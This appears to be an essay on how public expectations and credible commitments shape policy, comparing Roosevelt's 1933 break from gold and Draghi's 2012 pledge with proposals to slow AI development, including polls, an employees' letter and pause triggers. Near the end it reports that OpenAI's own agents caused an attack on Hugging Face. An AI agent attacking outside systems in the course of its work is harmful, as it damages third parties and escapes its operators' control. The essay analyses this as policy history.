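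In *Great Expectations and the End of the Depression*, Eggertsson (2008) uses an economic model to estimate that the change of regime accounts for about 70% to 80% of the recovery in output and prices between 1933 and 1937. Beliefs can have such large effects in this kind of model when short-term interest rates are near zero, as they were then. Eggertsson and Pugsley find that under those conditions, output and inflation respond strongly even when the public's estimate of the chance of a future policy change moves by only a few percentage points.

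Roosevelt could act on what he said. The United States held a third of the world's gold, so market pressure did not force him to devalue and could not stop him. He had already imposed controls on gold and foreign exchange, and federal spending rose by $2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 1934. Temin and Wigmore think the recovery needed both a "single, visible act" and further actions to show that the change would last.

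In February, President-elect Roosevelt's talk of devaluation was enough to set off a run on the dollar that helped cause a banking crisis. Even his inauguration did not convince currency markets. According to Crooked Timber's *Definitely finally actually not mistakably off the gold standard* (2015), the price of gold rose slightly, then settled back to its official level of about $20.67 an ounce until he took further action in April.

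Critics dispute both the change of regime and its benefits. The economist Steven Horwitz, in *Great Apprehensions, Prolonged Depression*, rejects Eggertsson's claim that "policy dogmas" bound the Hoover administration. Federal spending had grown under Hoover, and Temin and Wigmore accept that he departed from orthodoxy in significant ways, though not on gold. The recovery was also incomplete. Production fell back in autumn 1933, and output stayed at least 25% below its earlier trend through the late 1930s, possibly because New Deal policies kept wages and prices too high.

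The announcement started the recovery quickly, but it did not change people's expectations permanently. The American Economic Association, summarising later work by Eggertsson and a co-author, describes how the recovery stalled in 1937 after the administration weakened its commitment.

### Draghi's promise in 2012

Expectations also worsened the euro area's debt crisis. Lenders who feared that Spain or Italy might default or leave the euro demanded higher interest, which made the debt harder to repay and default more likely. In late July 2012 Spain's ten-year borrowing cost passed 7.5%.

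On 26 July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in London that it would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". Borrowing costs began to fall at once. In September the ECB set out a programme to buy unlimited amounts of short-term bonds issued by governments that accepted the conditions of a European rescue, though it has never bought a bond under the programme. By the end of the year Spain was paying about 5.3% to borrow.

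Draghi's promise of unlimited bond purchases was credible largely because the ECB creates euros, so speculators could not outlast it as they could a fixed fund. The promise achieved more than the ECB's earlier programme, which had bought more than €200 billion of bonds since 2010. The relief from those purchases never lasted, partly because the bank had presented them as limited and temporary.

His speech was one of several causes. European leaders had agreed in June to create a common bank supervisor, and the governments in trouble were already cutting their deficits. Germany's chancellor voiced support the day after the speech, which mattered because Germany's central bank opposed the plan. No country ever used the programme, but if one in serious trouble had, disagreements over the conditions might have surfaced.

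Lenders feared that the bonds would have no buyer, and Draghi could personally offer one. Nobody in AI is in that position, because a chief executive can speak for only one company and an American president cannot speak for China.

### What the public believes about AI

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

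These opinions are not new, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed them little. In a poll that YouGov (2026) finished on 1 June, before the attack, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. Other polls from before the attack put the figure between about 60% (of registered voters, according to Fox News) and 71% (of Americans, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*), so differences in wording and method could hide a small change. In July 2023, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI down, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), though the think tank that commissioned the poll favours caution. There is still no federal law to slow AI, despite three years of majority support.

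Partisan differences may be growing. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's. Part of the change may come from differences in the pollsters' methods, but it also fits President Trump's public opposition to a slowdown. If slowing AI becomes a partisan cause, a president's announcement will persuade fewer of the other party's voters. Low trust in both parties is another obstacle, since 39% of adults trust neither to handle AI well.

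How much support there is depends on what the slowdown would involve:

- In September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 73% put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries.
- Most people in another September poll wanted to slow AI but few wanted to stop it, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports.
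- The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control, found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved AI safe.

Many people apparently want everyone to slow down but don't want to let China win, like a player in the coordination game. They might support a treaty but oppose an American pause without one.

Public belief also affects AI less directly than it affected the economy in 1933. Americans who expected prices to rise helped the economy recover through their own spending, but Americans who now think AI is moving too fast have to persuade lawmakers or companies to act.

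### What the employees' letter can signal

In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies and others signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a "real risk" that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI later, not for an immediate pause.

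The signatories had quite different expectations. They included Thomas, who gave the 40% estimate, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with "even moderate prudence". Ball had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. People with such different expectations can agree to build a way to slow AI development, but they would probably disagree about when to use it.

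By Morris and Shin's reasoning, the letter was valuable mainly because it was public. Employees at each company could see that people at rival companies shared their worry, and executives knew that their competitors had seen it too. But the signatories did not control their companies' training schedules, and they promised nothing about their own work. Rivals would learn more from a pledge to stop work under stated conditions, especially if the engineers who run the largest training jobs signed it.

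### Why forecasters can't agree on a trigger

Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreements about AI policy come down to how fast people expect AI to progress. Those expectations vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change society. Hammond wrote in August that a simple projection of release dates implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that companies would release them so often. Even the AI Futures Project's staff differ by years over when AI will fully automate coding.

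People who start this far apart can see the same warning and rationally disagree about what to do. Suppose a pause is justified only if an intelligence explosion is more likely than not, and an alarm sounds that is five times as likely to sound during an explosion as otherwise. Someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 30% should raise it to 68%, and will want to pause. A sceptic who had put it at 1% should raise it only to about 5%, and will refuse. The sceptic would need evidence more than 99 times as likely in an explosion as otherwise. By the time it appeared, the other person might think it was too late to act.

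A panel choosing a trigger would face the same problem. Sceptics would expect a sensitive trigger to cause false alarms, while people who expect rapid change would consider a strict one useless. Better measurement would help, because both groups would revise their views as the results came in.

A sceptic who expects that a strict trigger for a pause will never be met loses little by agreeing to it. The two sides may therefore find it easier to agree on a conditional pause now than on an actual pause later, provided they can settle who will judge the evidence. They could start with a strict trigger and agree to review it as forecasts improve.

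### Would an accident create support?

Some advocates of slowing AI hope that a visible accident will persuade people where years of argument have failed. The forum essay *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a common version of this hope, in which the US government "wakes up" to the danger and proposals such as a treaty with China suddenly become acceptable.

Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* gives several reasons not to rely on this. A useful shock may never come, because safeguards could prevent the smaller accidents and leave only a very large one. Leicht also argues that near misses rarely change politics. People may fail to connect an accident with AI until attention has moved on. After a cyberattack, for instance, officials would repair the damaged systems first and might learn only much later that the attackers had used AI.

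Even a shock that everyone notices could lead to the wrong policy. Leicht's example is France in the 1930s, which responded to the German threat by strengthening the Maginot Line, but German forces went around it. A scandal over faked videos might similarly produce media rules unrelated to the pace of AI research. He thinks the first shock matters most, because parties respond to it by taking positions and passing laws that are hard to change after the second.

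Leicht wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face, which partly contradicts him. The damage was limited, so the attack was close to a near miss, but it drew wide attention and OpenAI publicly identified its own agents as the cause. Yoshua Bengio said the summer's incidents "should serve as a wake-up call", and Senator Bernie Sanders used them to demand a pause. By September, 69% of Americans had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown.

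The results better support Leicht's view. Public opinion about the pace of AI barely changed, and Congress passed no law to slow it. OpenAI mostly responded by tightening security, which was the right fix for that failure but did not settle how fast AI should advance. A later accident might have a larger effect, particularly if it harmed many people.

The public's response would depend on the kind of accident, because people worry about several risks from AI. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would lead to human extinction. A wave of layoffs could therefore create strong support for protecting workers but little for limits on training.

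In *Our current big stupid*, a forum writer predicted a moment when 40% of people would realise that AI could take over, and complained that researchers had no plan for using that support. A third of the public is close to that level. Some who replied worried that the issue would split along party lines, as Covid precautions had. Chatham House's ready-made treaties are one answer to the complaint, because governments would have a text ready to sign after an accident. But a shock could make governments more afraid of coming second as well as more afraid of AI, and they might then race harder and leave the treaties unsigned.
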